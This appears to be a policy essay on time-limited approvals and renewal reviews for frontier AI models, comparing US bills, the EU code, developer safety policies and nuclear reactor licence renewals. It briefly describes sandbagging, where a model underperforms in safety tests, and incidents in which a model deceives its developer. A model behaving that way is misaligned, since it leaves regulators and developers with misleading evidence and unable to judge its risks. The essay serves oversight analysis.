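| The developer's compliance with its framework | Every year, through an independent audit |
| A frontier model | When a significant change in how the developer deploys it calls for a new risk assessment |
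| A verifier's license | When the government makes any of several findings, including that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete |
| Federal requirements for safety frameworks | At least once a year |
| The computing and spending thresholds that decide who is covered | At least every two years, though the agency can only raise them |

The July bill lists the topics that rules on verifiers' licenses must cover. The list includes how to apply and when the government must revoke a license, but not how long a license lasts.

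An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, similarly combined scheduled and event-triggered requirements. Under the draft, developers would have reviewed their frameworks every year and published a new report with each new or substantially modified model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Other proposals also put the main check at the start. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which the Department of Energy would test powerful models before they reached the market. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required permits both to train and to release the riskiest systems. The American debate has focused far more on whether developers should need permission than on how long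 it should last.

### The case for an end date

An expiry date would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as it does to a reactor's owner. Jacobs' office describes the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Suppose a model passes its tests in 2027, but in 2029 researchers with better methods find that it helps noticeably more with cyberattacks than those tests showed. It would fail the 2029 standard, but nobody can show that a disaster is close. A regulator with only an emergency power might have to leave it alone. If the approval expired in 2029, the developer would have to show that the model was still safe enough. The developer also has most of the evidence, including the weights and usage records, and employs the people who built the model.

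An expiry date also changes what happens when a regulator does nothing. If an approval has no end date, the model stays in service when a busy or timid agency never gets around to revoking it. An approval that expired would instead take the model out of service, unless the law let it continue while a renewal application was pending, as it does for reactors.

A model's approval may need to expire even though its weights, unlike a reactor vessel's steel, do not wear out, because the evidence behind the approval gets old. Testers find new ways to draw out the model's abilities, and users connect it to tools that did not exist when it was approved. The July FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem, since a verifier would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It would make sense to reopen the assessments made with those methods as well.

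### The case against

The most obvious objection is that developers replace their models too quickly for a long term to matter. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and keeps each in service for two years. With a four-year term like the one for Annex III certificates, none of its approvals would come up for renewal. With a one-year term, each model would need one renewal, so the regulator would handle two first approvals and two renewals every year. A six-month term would raise the number of renewals to six a year. Hashim and colleagues call even the eighteen months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect a "very, very long wait."

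That is a good reason not to copy the terms used for reactors or medical devices, but it doesn't apply to every model. Some stay inside products for years, and their approvals are the most likely to go out of date. A short term might also take reviewers away from new models, which are probably more dangerous than the old ones they replace.

Deadlines may also favor large firms, because a renewal costs much the same whatever the company's size. The July FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that has more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a "very large" one as having more than $5 billion in revenue. A $2 million renewal would take 4 percent of revenue at the lower threshold and 0.04 percent at the higher one, but it would equal only 0.2 percent of the minimum that a large developer has spent on AI. The objection is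 therefore weak for companies that train frontier models and much stronger for a small firm that sells a hiring tool. The European Union recognized a version of this problem when it set out to amend the AI Act, and wanted to extend some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones.

Users may also come to depend on a model. A hospital that has spent a year checking how well one version reads its X-rays would have to start again if the approval lapsed, and the replacement might do worse on its patients. The more people rely on a model, the harder it becomes for a regulator to let its approval expire. The NRC faced similar pressure over Diablo Canyon, where it waived the deadline for renewal applications because California needed the electricity. A regulator could reduce this pressure by first closing an expired model to new customers and giving existing ones several months to move.

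Opponents of expiry can also argue that a power to revoke is enough, since the government can use it at any time, not only when a term ends. Congress is considering several such powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July bill, notes that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

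An expiry date depends on a kill switch, because an order to stop a model on a certain date is useless if nobody can stop it. Revocation is clearly better than expiry for sudden dangers, but a regulator must first learn of the problem, as the NRC must before using its powers over aging reactors. The regulator also needs enough staff to act, and judging by the essay's title, the July bill did little to provide them.

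### Ending an approval after a change

A regulator could instead let an approval last until a specified event occurs. The July FRONTIER Act offers examples of what those events might be. Its examples of substantial modifications include releasing a weight, adding a new feature, and introducing a new ability to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. It also defines "critical safety incidents," which include unauthorized access to weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another essay on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. The bill does not end approvals after such events, but another law could.

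This approach suits AI better than review on a fixed schedule in most respects. The review happens when the risk has changed, whether after three weeks or three years, and a developer that does not change a harmless model does not have to keep justifying it. The approach also covers the release of weights, the one change that no later review can undo, as long as the review comes before the release.

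It has three gaps, though. A developer could make ten updates, none of them substantial, that together produce a very different model. The rules would have to measure each update against the version that passed, not against the previous update.

Harm can also build up through events that are each too small to count as an incident. In the July bill, incidents defined by harm must each involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that helped with thousands of small frauds might never cause an incident that large, but reviewers could add up the harm at a scheduled review.

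The most serious gap concerns changes outside the model. If the list of events that reopen an approval covers only the developer's actions, the approval won't be reopened when outsiders find a new way around the model's safeguards. The EU's AI Act has a gap of this kind. Most high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company could keep selling a hiring tool from 2026 for years without meeting the rules if it left the design alone. Similarly, the doubts about Yankee Rowe's reactor vessel arose during work toward renewal, not from a single event.

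An approval works better if it ends on a fixed date or after a listed change, whichever comes first. Federal agencies similarly review their computer systems both at intervals and after certain events. For a model that a developer runs on its own servers, a limit of one or two years seems about right. It would rarely affect models that were soon replaced, but it would require a new approval for the few that stayed in service. A hospital's approval to use a model could last longer, perhaps four years as in the EU, if each new version of the model triggered a review.

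A regulator could also let the evidence expire but not the permission, as the NRC now proposes for early site permits. The model would stay in service, but after a year its developer could no longer rely on the old test results and would have to run current tests within a set time. This would cause less disruption than ending the permission and would still put the burden on the developer. It would work only if the regulator were willing to stop a model whose developer missed the deadline or whose new results were bad.

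## What an AI renewal review could examine

A reactor's time-limited aging analyses are based on a stated number of years. An AI approval also rests on assumptions that hold only for a while, but often nobody has written down how long.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A test of dangerous abilities measures what testers managed to get a model to do, which depends on their methods as well as on the model's weights. For example, testers may let the model try a task many times and keep the best answer, or have it reason step by step before answering. In October 2024 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques like these (Anthropic 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but confirming that would require better tests.

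A model may also perform worse in a safety test than in ordinary use, which researchers call sandbagging. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety policy, tells testers to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. If testers didn't notice the sandbagging when the regulator approved the model, the original score could have made the model look much safer than it was.

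More testing can change a company's judgment of a model within weeks. OpenAI first thought that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had convinced it that Astra did. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so no approval had gone out of date, but a company's judgment could change in the same way after a release.

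Some tests also become too easy to be useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models reach top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. A reviewer in 2029 would learn little from a 2026 report that compared a model with its rivals on such a test.

### The falling cost of an attack

An approval may assume that only skilled or wealthy attackers could misuse a model. Suppose a regulator approves a model partly because bypassing its safeguards would take $1 million of work by other AI systems. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of bypassing the safeguards fell at the same rate, it would be about $455 after three years ($1,000,000 ÷ 13³).

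Roodman and Bye did not apply their figure to misuse, and other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and cites an estimate of 3.23-fold for one set of competition math problems.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After three years | Time until the attack costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $76,900 | $455 | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $1,000 | 2.0 years |
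| 5-fold | $200,000 | $8,000 | 2.9 years |
| 3.23-fold | $309,600 | $29,700 | 3.9 years |

The result after three years depends heavily on the rate, but at every rate in the table the attack would cost less than $10,000 before a four-year certificate expired. Even if the regulator had required a barrier ten times higher than it thought necessary, the extra protection would be gone in about eleven months at 13-fold a year, or seventeen months at fivefold.

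There are good reasons not to take the $455 literally. Roodman and Bye measured scores in math, science and games, and call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. An attack is open-ended work, with failed attempts and results that someone has to check, so its cost may fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The trend could also stop.

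The calculation applies only to the part of the cost that pays for AI. If $600,000 of the original $1 million went to human experts and equipment and $400,000 to AI, the total after three years would still be about $600,000. An approval should therefore state what makes up each barrier, so a later reviewer can tell which part has fallen.

Cheaper AI can also make an old model less important. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, refusing to renew the old one would prevent little harm. This argument is sometimes right, but it is convenient for developers, since each can point to the others' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval from its board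 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A regulator should at least check that the alternative can do the same harm.

### Safeguards, small changes and new uses

Attackers keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards after its approval, and may share what they find. In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers." A reviewer should therefore test the current safeguards against current attacks rather than rely on results from the first approval.

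A developer can also weaken protection gradually through changes that each seem minor. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 200, and the developer suspends an account after five such requests. The developer later relaxes the filter to stop it from blocking harmless questions, so that it misses one in 100. It also raises the limit to twenty requests and lets each customer open five accounts. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, the effects are:

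| Arrangement | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At approval | 5 | 2.5% |
| Relaxed filter only | 5 | 4.9% |
| Higher limit only | 20 | 9.5% |
| Five accounts only | 25 | 11.8% |
| All three changes | 100 | 63.4% |

Three teams might each accept one of these changes without anyone calculating the last row.

People may also start using a model in ways the regulator did not consider. A hospital might buy a system to draft letters and then let staff use it to decide which patients to see first. Scale matters even when the use stays the same. A model that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations would do so once a day at a million conversations a day, and a hundred times a day at a hundred million.

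Safety standards change quickly too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, one of which revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

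Newer standards can also be weaker. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, arguing that a company that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful rivals. A renewal review that held a model only to its developer's latest policy might be easier to pass than the original review, so the regulator needs its own standard.

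### What developers already reassess

The European Union has the most detailed rules for keeping this evidence current. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Before releasing one, a developer that has signed the code must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold." This requirement is useful because it makes the developer identify the assumptions most likely to fail while the people who made them still work there.

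The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that the explanation is no longer valid. The code's examples include a listed condition being met, a material change in the model or its use, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods. If a planned change to the model calls for an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Safety cases could serve a similar purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was still working toward.

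According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a second team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training at once if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect.

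The main arrangements combine schedules and triggers:

| Arrangement | Schedule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, report on a model | Every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Reason to believe that the safety explanation no longer holds |
| EU code, developer's overall safety framework | Every twelve months | Reason to believe that the framework is inadequate or that the developer is not following it |
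| Anthropic, company-wide Risk Report | Every three to six months | A separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks |
| Anthropic, outside review of whether it followed its procedures | About once a year | None |
| OpenAI, list of dangerous abilities to track | "Periodically" | Significant new information |
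| OpenAI, safety case for training | Before starting or continuing a run | A problem that may invalidate the case |

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document on legal compliance. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and assess the framework at least once a year.

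The EU code's six-month rule allows an older model to stay in service without a scheduled update, which matters for renewal. The rule covers only a developer's most capable models, and the developer can skip the update if the model's abilities and behavior have not changed. The triggers still apply to an older model, but someone has to notice when a trigger occurs. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better here because they cover every model the company offers to the public.

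All these arrangements are continuing oversight, even those that run on a schedule. So are the code's requirements to monitor models after release, report serious incidents and give outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes another, in which four outside organizations assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Under each arrangement, a model stays in service unless someone decides to restrict or withdraw it.

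### What a renewal would add

Nobody has yet run a renewal review of a frontier model, so its benefits can only be inferred from reactors and from gaps in these policies. The clearest benefit is a new decision in which the developer has to justify keeping the model in service. Under the EU code, the developer judges whether its own model's risks are acceptable, although the AI Office sees the report. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report. If an approval expired, the regulator would also have to be satisfied for the model to stay in service.

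This would matter most when the evidence is unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. At a renewal, such doubts would count against the developer. That could be unfair if the model is harmless, so the regulator should be able to renew an approval with restrictions, such as fewer tools or a smaller group of users.

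Developers have accepted part of this principle. Anthropic recommends that outside parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). An expiry date would extend that duty to older models still in use.

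At renewal, a reviewer could also read the whole record at once and compare the present system with current standards. The EU code requires a log of changes with every updated report, but lets developers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate." That saves work, but after several updates the report may contain parts that nobody has looked at for years.

Neither of these requires an expiry date, however. Periodic reviews of reactors, which cover fourteen safety factors, do both without ending a plant's license. An AI regulator could order a similar review every year or two. An expiry date is needed only to change what happens if the regulator does nothing.

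A public hearing doesn't require an expiry date either, but renewal would be a natural time to hold one. The EU code suggests surveys and discussions with people a model may affect, and developers publish summaries of their reports when necessary. These measures give the public much less than a right to see evidence and question the developer. Opponents of Oyster Creek's renewal at least got to see company documents.

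Hearings on AI would be harder to run than hearings on reactors. A model may affect people in every country, not just those who live nearby, so the law would have to decide who could take part. Canada's practice of hearing anyone with an interest or relevant knowledge seems a better start than the NRC's strict rules on standing. Some evidence would also have to stay secret, because an account of how testers defeated a safeguard could help attackers. The regulator could let vetted outside experts question that evidence in private and hold the rest of the hearing in public.

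### Questions for the review

The following questions combine the EU code's triggers with lessons from reactor renewals. They are suggestions, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Question | Evidence the developer could provide |
|---|---|
| Could a determined user now get more out of the model than the original testers did? | New tests with current methods and tools, some by outsiders using a version without safeguards |
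| Who could afford to misuse it today? | A new estimate that separates the cost of AI from the cost of materials and human skill |
| Do the present safeguards stop current attacks? | Recent attack tests and a record of every known failure, including how long each repair took |
| What do all the changes since approval add up to? | A comparison of the present system with the approved one |
| Who uses the model, for what and how often? | Usage records, complaints, incidents and near misses |
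| Would the model win approval today? | A list of the current requirements it fails, with reasons for keeping it in service |
| What would make the new approval invalid? | Measurable conditions, each with a named person to watch for it |

Like a reactor owner with an old calculation, the developer could answer many of these questions by showing that the original result still holds, redoing the work, or managing the risk. An old test of medical advice might still be valid if neither the model nor the patients using it had changed. An estimate of attackers' costs would usually need redoing. The developer might manage a known weakness by monitoring use and suspending accounts, but that is a poor answer where a single misuse could cause a catastrophe, because monitoring might detect it too late.

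### Cost, staff and routine approval

Developers could reasonably object that repeated reviews cost money and take safety researchers away from new models. Short deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic once required new tests every three months. It finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to improve their methods, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a good argument against very frequent renewals, but a weaker one against renewals every year or two.

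A regulator could also reduce the cost of renewal by letting developers cover related models in one report and smaller companies provide less detail, as the EU code already does. Cheaper AI would help too, because testers can use the same systems that attackers use to search for weaknesses. Human experts won't become cheaper in the same way, so reviewers should save them for questions that automated tests cannot settle.

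The shortage of qualified staff is a harder problem. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They had assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the EU's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. If half of a 100-person unit worked on renewals, each of 60 models would get about ten months of one person's time every year. With 300 models, each would get two months, which seems too little for a review that must repeat tests and read the whole record.

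A regulator with too few staff to review every renewal carefully should do fewer full reviews and do them well. It could limit full reviews to models with dangerous abilities or very wide use, and let the others continue with an updated report. If it could not manage even that, expiry dates would probably make things worse, because staff would have to either neglect new models or approve old ones without much thought.

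The reactor record suggests that AI renewals could become routine approvals. The NRC has never refused a first renewal, and the 2007 audit found that its reviewers often repeated owners' words. Someone reviewing an AI model could just as easily copy the developer's summary. The public might then trust the model more for having passed a second review, even though nobody had re-examined it.

To prevent this, the regulator could assign someone outside the original team to write a dissent, as OpenAI's guidelines require for training. It could also have a second team repeat a few randomly chosen renewal reviews each year, with access to the model and its usage records. The regulator should publish what each review found and what the developer changed as a result. If the second team kept finding serious problems the first had missed, the regulator would know its reviews were too lenient, even if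 all its refusals had been correct.
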